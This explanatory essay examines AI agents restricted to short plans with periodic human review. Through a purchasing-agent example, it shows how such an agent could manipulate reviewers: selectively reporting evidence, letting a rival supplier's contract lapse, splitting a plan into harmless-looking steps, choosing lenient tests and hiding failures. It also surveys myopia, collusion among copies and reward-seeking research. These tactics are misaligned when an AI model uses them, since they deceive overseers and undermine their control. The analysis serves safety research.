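# How an AI agent limited to short plans could manipulate its reviewers, and what would prevent it

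## Short plans, review points and the problem they leave

An AI agent is an AI system that makes and carries out plans in an open-ended setting. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives making phone calls and buying goods online as examples. One proposed safeguard lets agents plan only a short way ahead and requires them to get approval before they continue. Companies often treat new employees similarly, giving them a small budget and a weekly meeting. The weakness of both arrangements is that whoever has to keep asking for permission has a reason to try to influence the person who grants it.

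Suppose a company uses an agent to do its purchasing. Every Monday morning the agent proposes the coming week's orders, and a purchasing manager accepts or refuses them. The agent may not plan past the following Monday, or order anything after that day without new approval. Each Monday morning is a *review point*, when the agent must stop and get approval before it continues. The manager is the *reviewer*, also called the "overseer" or "supervisor" in many papers. A panel or another AI system could also be the reviewer. Everything the agent does between two review points is one *step*, even if it includes forty emails and a dozen orders. The *plan length* is how far ahead the agent may work out or carry out actions before the next review point, which in this case is a week.

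Two more terms come from reinforcement learning, the training method behind most of this discussion. An agent's *policy* is the learned rule that determines what it does in each situation. *Reward* is the score its behaviour receives during training, which adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Approval*, the reviewer's judgment of a proposed step, can serve as permission, reward, or both. The manager's approval on Monday allows the orders to go out. If the developers also use that approval as reward in training, it affects what the agent will propose in future.

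*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines a step more narrowly, as ending at any reward or any response from the environment that the policy could react to. By that definition, a week in which suppliers answer emails contains many steps. This matters for training because a weekly reward still reinforces everything the agent did during the week to earn it.

### Why long plans look dangerous

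One worry is that AI agents will seek power. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concentrates on systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, make and execute plans using models of the world, and represent fairly accurately what gaining and keeping power over people would achieve. Such a system can work out that money, access or influence would help with almost any long project. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route at about 5% by 2070, and called the figure highly unstable. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues more bluntly that for agents with superhuman planning, seizing control is often the best strategy for whatever goal they have. These are arguments about incentives, not measurements, but they explain the appeal of short plans. Power takes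 time to gather and its benefits come later, so seeking it would do little for a plan that has to produce results by next Monday.

The other worry is that nobody can judge a long plan. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the match between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the grandmaster Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game baffled top players, who took it for a blunder and saw that it was brilliant only after the game. Go has an exact reward, because a program either wins or loses, but purchasing doesn't. When an agent with an imperfect reward does something baffling, it has either found a good strategy that humans missed or reached an unfamiliar situation where bad behaviour earns a high reward. Farquhar and colleagues think it is unsafe to assume that people can tell which has happened, or even notice that they need to ask. Longer tasks make this worse because they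 allow more possible sequences of actions, lead to stranger situations and give the agent time to tamper with oversight tools.

There are also more ordinary reasons for short plans and review points. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes agents that drift into unsafe behaviour so gradually that the cause is hard to trace. It also notes that an agent can take needless risks and still finish its task, and a measure of success at the end won't penalise those risks. The existing remedies it lists include checkpointing and receding-horizon replanning, both of which take extra time. In receding-horizon replanning, the agent plans a short stretch, carries out the beginning of it and plans again.

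*Reward hacking* means getting high reward through behaviour the designers would not want, and Farquhar and colleagues divide it into two kinds. In *single-step* reward hacking, the policy receives a high reward for one undesired action, as when a chatbot flatters its user's opinions because users rate agreement highly. In *multi-step* reward hacking, the policy earns a high total reward by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are necessary and neither of which is enough alone. For example, an early step might spoil the evaluation of a later one. A reviewer who looks at each step separately could easily miss the strategy.

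The main argument against limiting agents to short plans is that long plans are useful. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) notes that people care about the state of the world decades from now and will want AI to serve that concern, which creates "quite a bit of pressure" towards long-term optimization. He is less sure that the valuable work needs systems with long-term goals of their own, at least where humans can check the work. The case for short plans under review depends on that doubt being right, because long projects must still work when divided into pieces that a reviewer can judge.

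### Where the limit can sit

A developer who advertises a "one-week agent" could mean three quite different things.

The limit may be part of how the agent is trained. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of present and future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The *optimization horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards influence what training reinforces now. *Myopic training* sets γ to zero, so that only the reward for a step reinforces that step.

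Suppose, for example, that spreading orders over several suppliers earns the purchasing agent 8 points this week and 8 next week, while concentrating them on one supplier earns 7 this week and 10 next week. With γ at 1, concentrating scores higher, 17 to 16. With γ at 0, only this week counts, so spreading scores higher, 8 to 7. The agent's preference switches at γ = 0.5.

Myopic training limits what training reinforces without necessarily limiting what the agent can think about. Farquhar and colleagues note that myopically trained agents can still behave coherently over longer stretches, just as language models that learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time can write a coherent paragraph. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) discusses myopic training under the confusing label "limited planning horizon", although the restriction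 applies to the training signal and not to any planner.

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) puts the limit in the planner. It defines an agent that acts indefinitely but chooses each action by projecting only N time steps ahead and adding up the rewards within those steps. Holtman claims several benefits for this design. The agent never invests in new capabilities that take more than N steps to pay off, which makes its actions easier for an overseer to interpret. A mistake in how its reward function values the far future has no immediate effect on safety. And if humans ever had to fight the agent openly, they could exploit its short planning horizon.

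These benefits require the agent's projection to stop at N, without any estimate of how things will go afterward. A chess program that searches four moves ahead and then scores the position by its chances of winning has a short search, but it is still playing for the end of the game. Similarly, a purchasing agent that looks one week ahead and then rates how promising the company's position will be on Monday is still planning for what happens after that week.

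The last place is the agent's permission to act, which lapses at the next review point. Holtman's paper contains a similar but simpler mechanism, an interlock that switches the agent from "go" to "stop" after a set number of time steps, in case humans can no longer oversee it. The Monday rule is a renewable version that restricts the agent's actions but not its reasoning. An agent could work out a full year of purchases, submit only the first week of them and still comply, unless its planner also enforced the one-week limit.

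So one of the three limits can apply to an agent without the others. If a company imposes the Monday rule on an agent whose developers trained it on year-end results, the agent will ask for approval one week at a time but will have learned habits that suit the whole year.

### From approval-directed agents to the leash

In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an agent might choose actions its overseer would approve of instead of pursuing a goal. Arbital hosts the essay as *Approval directed agents*, in which the overseer is called Hugh and the agent Arthur. Hugh doesn't have to rate any actions himself, because Arthur estimates the rating he would give each one if he spent hours considering it with help from computers and assistants. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

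The scheme limits how well Arthur can perform. When he plays chess, he makes the moves that Hugh would think good, which may not be the best ones, so a decision has to look good to both of them. Christiano accepted this partly because he expected the failures to be mild. An agent that follows the ratings of an apathetic Hugh would do lackadaisical work and someone would notice, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal has reason to conceal the problem from its users. He thought the most important of the open questions he listed was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent agent of this kind without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it.

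Christiano's scheme has no regular reviews. Arthur picks every action by predicting Hugh's approval and consults the real Hugh only occasionally, chiefly when the stakes are high. Ought (2022), a research organisation, came closer to a schedule of reviews when it argued for supervising process rather than outcomes. In one of its examples, a business adviser trained on outcomes learns from returns and picks actions that look good in hindsight. If the adviser is trained on process instead, it imitates actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining them. For a long task, process supervision means finding short subtasks that each make sense on their own.

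Ought preferred supervising process to supervising outcomes because outcome data is expensive or impossible to get for questions that take thirty years to resolve, and because capable systems will eventually game outcome measures. It also acknowledged that training a whole system end to end on a single metric almost always improves that metric, and that such systems had already displaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing.

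Holden Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (August 2022) follows an imaginary AI company called Magma. An AI system asked for a much better solar panel might give factory workers unexplained instructions, and people would reward it when the panel worked. Or it might explain the engineering so well that a human team could work out the rest of the process. Karnofsky preferred something closer to the second approach. He suggested that Magma ask for a legible guide to a technology, which humans and other AI systems would then evaluate, and avoid telling a system to do everything needed to develop and manufacture it.

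In the short talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed that capable systems should ask a human for permission before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone, and that the human should have to understand the reasons before agreeing. He called this a leash, but admitted that the word is a little misleading because the model itself would enforce the restriction. He also called the idea "deeply flawed". Reviews slow things down, so there would be pressure to get rid of them. His most serious objection was that regulators might use the requirement to keep AI out of work it should be allowed to do.

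Neither objection concerns an AI that manipulates the person reviewing its plans. Schulman did not need to address this, because his talk starts from a future in which the most powerful systems basically do what people intend. Without that assumption, short plans and review points must also constrain an AI that may try to manipulate its reviewers, which is much harder.

Agents are now commonly designed to ask for approval. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* recommends requiring approval to help keep agents safe and accountable, and Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent ask before it finalises an expensive purchase. They also expect users to want fewer such interruptions as agents become more reliable. Something similar has happened with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues,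 2026) explains that users used to choose between a default mode that often asked for human approval and a full-access mode that avoided these interruptions but reduced oversight. Since April 2026 they have also been able to have a separate agent approve or deny actions that cross the boundary of the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which Codex works. These reviews are triggered by the kind of action, whereas the purchasing agent's review happens on a set date. Because the reviewer is also an agent, Codex could influence its reviewer without persuading a person.

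### The purchasing agent's three routes

Suppose the purchasing agent has a preference its owners never intended, which is to make the company dependent on one supplier. Perhaps training rewarded smooth deliveries and this supplier happened to provide them. Reviewers would reject a proposal to drop all the other suppliers, whichever Monday the agent made it. But the agent can still make the company dependent on that supplier without breaking the Monday rule.

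The agent could shape the evidence. The manager knows the suppliers mainly through the agent's reports, and the agent could mention every late delivery by the rivals and leave out the favourite's price rises without writing anything false.

An agent limited to short plans could choose a step that makes later approval likely. Suppose a factory's contract with its second supplier runs out on Thursday. The agent proposes a sensible list of orders for the week but leaves out renewing the contract. The following Monday the factory needs parts that only one supplier can deliver in time, and the manager approves the agent's proposal to order from that supplier because there is no alternative.

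Or it could split the plan into steps that each look harmless, moving one or two small orders a week to the favoured supplier, each for a defensible reason. After a year the company would depend on that supplier without that decision ever having appeared on a Monday list.

If approval also serves as the agent's reward, the definitions of reward hacking apply differently to these routes. A misleading report is a single-step hack because it can win approval within a single week. Letting the contract lapse is a multi-step hack because it earns nothing extra that week but removes an alternative that might well have beaten the later proposal. The small orders fit the definition of a multi-step hack badly. They cause harm only in combination, but each earns approval in its own week, so a training method that ignores all later rewards would still reinforce every one of them.

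## Why a limit on plan length does not limit an agent's aims

An agent that plans only a short way ahead can still pursue long-term aims. A chess program that searches one move ahead still plays to win the game if it scores each position by the chance of winning from there, because the scores already account for later moves. Similarly, a purchasing agent that plans only a week at a time would move the company towards dependence on one supplier if it rated starting the next week with one supplier above starting it with four.

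An agent can also forecast far ahead while caring only about the near term. It might work out a year of consequences just to guess what the manager will think of this week's list, because the manager's rating is all it cares about. So a developer who measures how far ahead an agent plans, or even forecasts, has not measured how far ahead its preferences extend.

### Two kinds of training, the same choices

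A piece of algebra shows that the same holds for training. Let M(s,a) be the approval that a reviewer gives to action a in situation s. Myopic training favours whichever action has the highest M and ignores what follows. Ordinary reinforcement learning can instead use a *Q-function*, which gives the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. The optimal Q-function satisfies

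Q(s,a) = R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′)

where R is the reward for the action, s′ is the situation it leads to, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Putting M in place of Q and rearranging gives

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′).

Any approval function is the optimal Q-function of some reward function. Far-sighted training on that reward and myopic training on the approval therefore have the same best policy.

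Suppose a task has two choices and γ is 1. The agent can first "prepare", which has an approval of 6 and leads to a final choice worth 9, or go "direct", which has an approval of 5 and leads to a final choice worth 4. Nothing comes after the final choice, so its reward equals its approval.

| First choice | Approval | Worth of final choice | Reward for first choice | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
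| Prepare | 6 | 9 | 6 − 9 = −3 | −3 + 9 = 6 |
| Direct | 5 | 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

Agents from both kinds of training choose "prepare". With ordinary training, the agent accepts a loss of 3 to collect 9 later, which looks like patience, while with myopic training it just takes the 6. Someone who saw only their choices could not tell them apart.

The conversion also works in the other direction. In the earlier purchasing example, spreading orders earned 8 points this week and 8 the next, while concentrating them earned 7 and then 10. A manager who foresaw both weeks and based approval on the total would give concentrating 17 and spreading 16. Myopic training on those approvals favours concentrating, even though γ is zero, because the approvals already count next week's points. The agent does best if it can estimate the same totals, which requires it to think about next week too.

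The danger of using approval as a reward depends on what the reviewer approves and how they decide, so it need not be as dangerous as other rewards. If a reviewer approved steps at random, the formula would still yield a reward function that made the resulting behaviour optimal, but nobody would expect that agent to gather power. A reviewer who marks down power-seeking steps regardless of what they might achieve trains a different agent from one who approves whatever seems likely to bring in the most money.

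The equivalence also depends on the agent being unable to influence the training setup. Suppose "direct" also gave the agent a way to sway the reviewer, so that the final choice received 20 instead of 4, while the reward for the first choice stayed at 1. Ordinary training would then favour "direct" by 21 to 6. Myopic training would still favour "prepare" by 6 to 5, which is why its supporters can claim that it removes an incentive to control later approvals. Reviewers can be influenced, so the condition fails in the case that matters most here. The equivalence is therefore good evidence that myopic training permits long-range thinking, but it gives little reason to think that such training does nothing about manipulation.

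### Myopic training and myopic reasoning

Myopic reasoning gives no weight to anything after the current step, and people hardly ever think that way. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, illustrates it with an employee who sincerely believes, while writing each email, that the world will end just before the email goes out and that the boss will then judge whether sending it would have been right. When the world doesn't end, the employee starts the next email with the same belief. Even a lazy or corrupt employee is more far-sighted than this, because they know they will see the boss again next week.

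Myopic training reinforces whatever internal process produced a high-scoring step. Very different processes can produce the same step, so the training doesn't install one particular way of thinking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which designers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. Its training score could not distinguish this aim from the intended one, because running to the right always led to the coin during training. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal.

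Byrnes argues that the same failure can occur with short steps and give the system a longer-term aim. In his setup, an AI system thinks in isolation and then proposes a step. Auditors examine a sample of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and the feedback from each audit applies only to what the system did since its previous step. But the auditors judge a proposal partly by the results they expect, and their expectations somewhat track what would really happen. A system that can forecast the future will therefore predict its audits better. Its forecasts become correlated with its reward, and it may end up wanting the outcomes it forecasts as well as a good audit.

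Much depends on how the system learns. Byrnes assumes an actor-critic design, in which one component chooses actions and another, the critic, learns to predict the reward they will bring. If several ways of predicting past rewards work equally well, he expects the critic to keep the first one it finds. For the purchasing agent, "the manager will rate this list highly" might predict reward well. So might a thought about the future, such as "the factories will still be running next month" or even "deliveries from the favoured supplier will keep arriving".

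He concedes that if the system ever gave up reward in the current step for something later, training would push it to stop, but he replies that it would hardly ever need to do this during training. Imagine one purchasing agent that wants high ratings and another that wants smooth deliveries next month. They might submit identical lists and receive identical ratings on two hundred ordinary Mondays, so training would strengthen the longer-term aim along with the shorter-term one. The two agents would behave differently only in an unfamiliar situation, perhaps when the second saw a chance to put its deliveries beyond the manager's control. Training could penalise that choice afterwards, but the penalty would come too late if the agent were capable enough to succeed on its first attempt.

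Holden Karnofsky, whom Byrnes quotes, agrees that this could happen but considers it noticeably less likely than the problem short steps are meant to solve, in which training rewards an AI system for pursuing unintended outcomes. Byrnes grants that short steps solve that narrower problem. They disagree about how often a capable system would develop longer-term aims that nobody had directly rewarded, and neither offers a measurement. Byrnes also warns that his argument may not apply to large language models, which are the basis of most current agents.

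Byrnes also makes a less speculative argument about ability. If a system can think for hours within a step, training rewards it for breaking problems into subgoals, inventing strategies and anticipating how an audit will go. These skills would also be useful for longer plans. Limiting a system to very little thought per step would ease Byrnes's worry, but he doubts that such a system could do much valuable work. Weekly reviews don't limit thought in this way, since a system can do an enormous amount of computation in a week.

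### How successive planners could serve one aim

A developer might respond by making each planner short-lived as well, shutting the purchasing agent down every Monday and starting a fresh copy, so that no copy runs long enough to benefit from a long scheme. But each copy would contain the same trained network, and so have the same preferences. If that network favours one supplier, every copy will favour it equally.

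These copies don't need to communicate. When one lets a contract lapse, the next starts in a company with fewer suppliers and continues from there. Stored notes would make continuity easier. A note calling the second supplier unreliable would influence later copies, even if none of them knew why an earlier copy wrote it. Wiping the notes between steps prevents this influence, but the copies still share preferences and inherit the company in the state earlier copies left it.

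All of this assumes that each planner cares about something beyond its own week. Planners that care only about their own reward are a harder problem. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) explores this problem with an imaginary button. Pressing it gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 points from its successor. A myopic agent should press it every time.

But suppose the agent reasons that its predecessor was nearly identical and faced the same decision. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and it gets 0. Refraining looks better by 9 points, even though the agent gives no weight to its successor's welfare. Treating one's own choice as evidence of what similar reasoners choose is called *superrationality*. An agent that considered only what its action causes would press, because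 it can't change what its predecessor did.

An agent's uncertainty about which step it is in can have a similar effect. Xu and Hubinger imagine that each press instead takes 10 points from every agent after the thousandth step. An agent would then refrain if it thought there was more than a 10% chance that it was past that step, because its expected loss would exceed the 1 point it would gain by pressing. They tentatively propose using an agent with a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, which would always defect against copies of itself and never wonder which step it was in. They note that agents using the standard causal decision theory would have reason to modify themselves to use a different one.

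These examples show what an agent might conclude if it reasoned in a certain way, but *Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) gives a reason to think that training usually won't produce such agents. Suppose a neural network could answer one question slightly worse in a way that made the next question much easier. If training scores each answer separately, the gain on the second question strengthens only the parts of the network that exploit the easier question. The parts that made it easier are penalized for the worse first answer and get no credit for the better second one, unless they happen to be the same parts. Over time, parts that don't worsen the first answer should replace them.

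Demski's main exception is an *inner optimizer*, a trained network that has learned to search for ways of achieving some objective. In this case, training credits one coherent structure, and free riders are less competitive. An inner optimizer might give perfectly myopic answers throughout training while holding longer-term values. It would not need to manipulate any of its training data, so a test for sacrifices during training could miss it.

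Researchers can test, at least in miniature, whether learning algorithms behave as this argument predicts. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes an experiment in which simple learners played a prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves. Cooperating lowered a learner's immediate reward by half a point and raised its reward at the next step by a full point. A learner that always cooperated would average 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for one that always defected. With γ at zero, only the immediate loss should count, so a properly myopic learner should defect.

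With a standard learning algorithm, the learners did defect. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that ran many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. Many of the populations then cooperated, although the rewards and the γ of zero had not changed. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement. It occurred even when the outer loop compared learners over a single step, so a longer horizon cannot explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner cooperating now had probably cooperated a moment earlier, so it was receiving the reward for that earlier cooperation and looked fitter than its rivals.

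Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action from experience, failed without any outer loop. In three of five runs with γ at zero, it settled at around 80 to 90% cooperation. Krueger and colleagues found that rotating learners among copies of the environment mostly fixed the problem in these small tests, because each learner's sacrifice then benefited a competing learner. Rotation did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender.

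These were toy learners, and the policy in the main experiment had a single adjustable number. They cooperated without reasoning about copies of themselves, which makes the result more worrying in one respect, because ordinary development practices could reproduce it. For example, a company that trains ten purchasing agents myopically and keeps the one with the best year-end figures has added an outer loop with a one-year horizon. A comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* makes a similar distinction between current training methods that reinforce individual actions, which should teach reward-seeking agents to defect, and selection among whole policies, which might teach them to collude.

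### Evidence from recent models

Højmark and colleagues, in a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, used much larger models to test whether reinforcement learning makes a model more responsive to its *grader*, the system that scores its work. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. A larger difference between the two copies' code, in the direction of the styles the grader was said to reward, meant that the model favoured the grader more strongly.

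Højmark and colleagues applied this measure to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while preferences among the other authorities stayed fairly flat. The tendency extended beyond coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, while the early version's behaviour depended on this only slightly. To check the method, they also measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. Its gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

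These results support part of the case about learned aims, because a general concern with what graders want grew during training on other tasks and influenced behaviour that looked like honesty. Højmark and colleagues did not compare training on short tasks with training on long ones, so the results provide little evidence about how far into the future this concern extends. A model might care only about pleasing its current grader, or it might please the grader in order to avoid modification or gain influence later. The study's definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both.

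Apollo Research thinks the first description probably fits current models better, but acknowledges in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) that all its results are consistent with either. It suggests testing this by changing what a model believes about its graders' power over its long-term goals. A model that wants approval for its own sake should keep seeking it from a grader with no such power, while one that seeks approval to protect a later plan should stop.

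## Shaping the evidence the reviewer sees

An agent that wants approval, for whatever reason, has a ready way to get it, because its last step produced much of the record the reviewer uses to judge its next proposal. By the time the purchasing manager starts the review on Monday, the agent has already chosen which suppliers to ask for quotes, decided which deliveries to inspect and written the summary. The same problem arises in coding when a model writes the tests later used to evaluate its work, as in one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. A rule against false statements would only partly help, because an agent can sway a decision just by choosing what to find out.

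### Approval without a false statement

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) asks whether one person can benefit from influencing another who is perfectly rational and knows exactly what the first is doing. In its example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a case and a judge convicts or acquits. The example's numbers also work for an agent and its reviewer.

Suppose that 30% of proposals are safe, and that both sides know this. The reviewer minds approving an unsafe proposal exactly as much as refusing a safe one, and so approves whenever the probability of safety is 0.5 or more. The agent wants approval either way. It chooses a test that passes every safe proposal and some fraction q of the unsafe ones. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a proposal is safe once it has passed is

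0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This is at least 0.5 only if 0.7q is at most 0.3, so q can be at most 3/7. The agent chooses q = 3/7 to get as many passes as possible. Out of 100 proposals, all 30 safe ones then pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones.

| Evidence, per 100 proposals | Approved | Unsafe but approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The agent's test | 60 | 30 | 70 |
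| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 100 |

Half of what the reviewer approves is unsafe, and the reviewer is right no more often than if it had refused everything unread. Yet nobody has lied, and the reviewer has reasoned correctly. A pass raises the estimate of safety from 0.3 to 0.5 and a fail lowers it to 0. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.3, as Bayes's rule requires. The agent gains because the reviewer approves at 0.5, and a fail leaves the agent no worse off, since the reviewer would have refused without the test.

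The agent's advantage from choosing a weak test depends on the reviewer making a yes-or-no decision. If the agent's reward were the reviewer's estimate of the probability of safety, every test would earn it 0.3 on average, so it would gain nothing by choosing a weak one.

A stricter reviewer also does better. If the reviewer requires a probability of at least t that a proposal is safe, the agent's best test gets 0.3/t of proposals approved, and a share 1 − t of those are unsafe. At t = 0.9, the reviewer approves a third of proposals, and one in ten of these is unsafe. But if the bar is stricter than the reviewer's own interests justify, the reviewer must commit to it before the agent chooses its test. *Information Bargaining* (2025), which repeats the game over many rounds, points out that committing to a rule only after learning the round's test does not change the game.

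The agent must also know how likely the reviewer thinks a proposal is to be safe before seeing the test result. A reviewer who privately thought that only 20% of proposals were safe would put the chance at about 37% after a pass and would refuse. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies people who start from different estimates. An agent unsure of the reviewer's estimate may have reason to choose a more informative test.

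The calculation assumes that the agent chooses the test, that the reviewer knows which test it chose, and that the agent must report the result honestly. If the reviewer chooses the test instead, they will ask for full disclosure, and approvals fall from 60 to 30, none of them unsafe. Few reviewers can get a perfect test, but they can at least pick one that errs by rejecting safe proposals rather than passing unsafe ones. This is the basic reason to require evidence that the agent did not produce. If the reviewer doesn't know how lenient the agent's test is, the result is worse than in the model. A reviewer who mistook a lenient test for a perfect one would approve whatever passed, and the agent could choose a test that every proposal passes.

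### Further tests that nobody sees

Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same without a duty to report everything, as long as the agent publicly chooses how much it will learn and can't fake anything. The agent can then withhold whatever it likes, but the reviewer knows how much the agent learned and can draw conclusions from its silence.

The situation is different when an agent can test in secret and choose which results to show. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, give the example of drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run others after approval and sometimes conceal or delay bad results. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, found that an agent can still gain from selecting evidence even when a wary reviewer discounts it.

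In their worked example, half of all products are good, and a buyer needs to be 75% confident that a product is good before buying it. The seller can run one private test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8 and so on, and shows the buyer a single pass if there is one. Each test passes every good product and a fifth of the bad ones. If the seller could run only one test, a pass would make the buyer 83% confident. But because the seller may get several tries, a bad product gets at least one pass a third of the time. The buyer knows this, so a pass makes them only 75% confident, which is still enough for them to buy. The seller makes a sale two-thirds of the time, exactly as often as a seller who had promised to run one public test and report the result.

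Dai and colleagues model evidence that arrives over several periods. After a public test, the sender can privately run follow-up tests, choosing each based on the results so far, and then disclose any selection of them. If the receiver knows the maximum number of follow-ups, the sender loses nothing, because it can run that many uninformative tests and show them all to prove that it is hiding nothing. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure of the number, whether the sender loses depends on whether it could still gain from more testing after the public test.

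Suppose the purchasing manager approves a trial order when at least one-third confident in a supplier, and a full contract when at least two-thirds confident. The agent values the trial order at 2 and the full contract at 3. A public test that leaves the manager one-half confident wins the trial order. The agent could then investigate privately and report only good news. A manager who suspects this will treat silence as a bad sign and trust the original result less, so the agent does worse than if it could promise to stop investigating.

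A plain yes-or-no decision doesn't give the reviewer this protection. In the 60% example, a pass already gets the agent all it wants and a fail proves the proposal unsafe, so further searching would add nothing. Suspicion of hidden follow-ups therefore need not reduce the agent's 60%. Evidence that arrives slowly may protect the reviewer more. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) studies information that takes time and effort from both sides, when neither can commit to future actions. It finds that the sender doesn't automatically have the power to commit that the original model gives it.

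### When the reviewer sees only part of what happened

The reviewers in these models may approve unsafe proposals, but they know how the agent selects its evidence. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They study *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare an AI system's attempts at a task and training reinforces the kind they prefer. In their version, the system sees everything that happens, while the person sees only part of it and guesses the rest. Standard training treats the person's preferences as if the person had seen everything, so it favours the policy that looks best to them.

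Let G be the true value of what the agent did, and G_obs the value the person would estimate from what they saw. The *overestimation error* is G_obs − G, and the *underestimation error* is G − G_obs, with each set to zero when it would be negative. Lang and colleagues average each error over everything a policy does and compare the policy with a reference policy, here the truly best one.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and it also looks better. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's but its true value is lower too. Neither definition requires intent. Overjustification is harmful even though it leaves the person better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets with an advisor for one hour a week. The student could cover last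 week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the full hour on it, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that when what the person sees depends only on what happened, without random noise, a policy that looks best without being best must show at least one of the two faults. Overestimation minus underestimation equals apparent value minus true value. If a policy looks at least as good as the reference but is truly worse, this difference is larger for the policy than for the reference, so its overestimation must be higher, its underestimation lower, or both.

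Their main example is an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. The agent has finished the first part, worth 1 point, and can stop there or attempt a second part. Suppose the attempt succeeds half the time. Success brings the total to 11, a visible failure brings it to −4, and a hidden failure brings it to −9, because the person dislikes concealment. If the log doesn't mention the second part, the agent either stopped or hid a failure. A person who thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure values such a log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1.

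| What the agent does | True average value | Value as it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the second part and shows failures | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempts the second part and hides failures | 1 | 5 |

Training on the preferences of a reviewer who thinks concealment is unlikely teaches the agent to hide failures. If the reviewer put the chance of concealment above 50%, a log that mentions no failure would look worse than one that reports a failure, and training would favour reporting failures.

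But suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the second part succeeds only one time in five. The agent should then stop after the first part and keep its 1 point. A reviewer who sees a 60% chance of concealment would value stopping at −5 and an open attempt at −1, which is the attempt's true value. Training therefore favours a pointless attempt because stopping looks suspicious, even when the agent has nothing to hide. Similarly, a purchasing agent under a distrustful manager might spend its week on unnecessary inspections.

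The problem disappears if the person sees everything, or if they know the agent's policy and reason perfectly from it, since apparent and true value are then equal on average. Lang and colleagues call the second condition unrealistic. A more practical approach is to give the training system a correct model of what the person believes on seeing each log, so that it can infer what they value from their feedback. This is certain to recover those values only if there is no *ambiguity*, meaning that all value functions that would have produced the same feedback differ by at most a constant.

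Ambiguity remains in the software example. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was prepared to hide a failure, so the feedback can't reveal how the person would value the two cases separately. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small simulated cases where standard training had failed. It found the best policy in three, but they attributed one success to luck because their theory had predicted that ambiguity would remain there. They also proved that without ambiguity, a slightly wrong model of the person's beliefs leads to only slightly wrong values. In some other cases, no way of giving feedback would help, because outcomes of different value look identical.

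In the model, what the person sees depends on the state of the world and never directly on what the agent tells them. This omission matters at review points, because an agent that writes its own Monday summary has more room to mislead the reviewer than the theorem covers.

### Experiments on human judges

All of these models assume that people weigh evidence sensibly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI systems can shift real people's opinions. Its four preregistered experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 paid online participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated their agreement again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. The discussions typically lasted 14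 minutes. The comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
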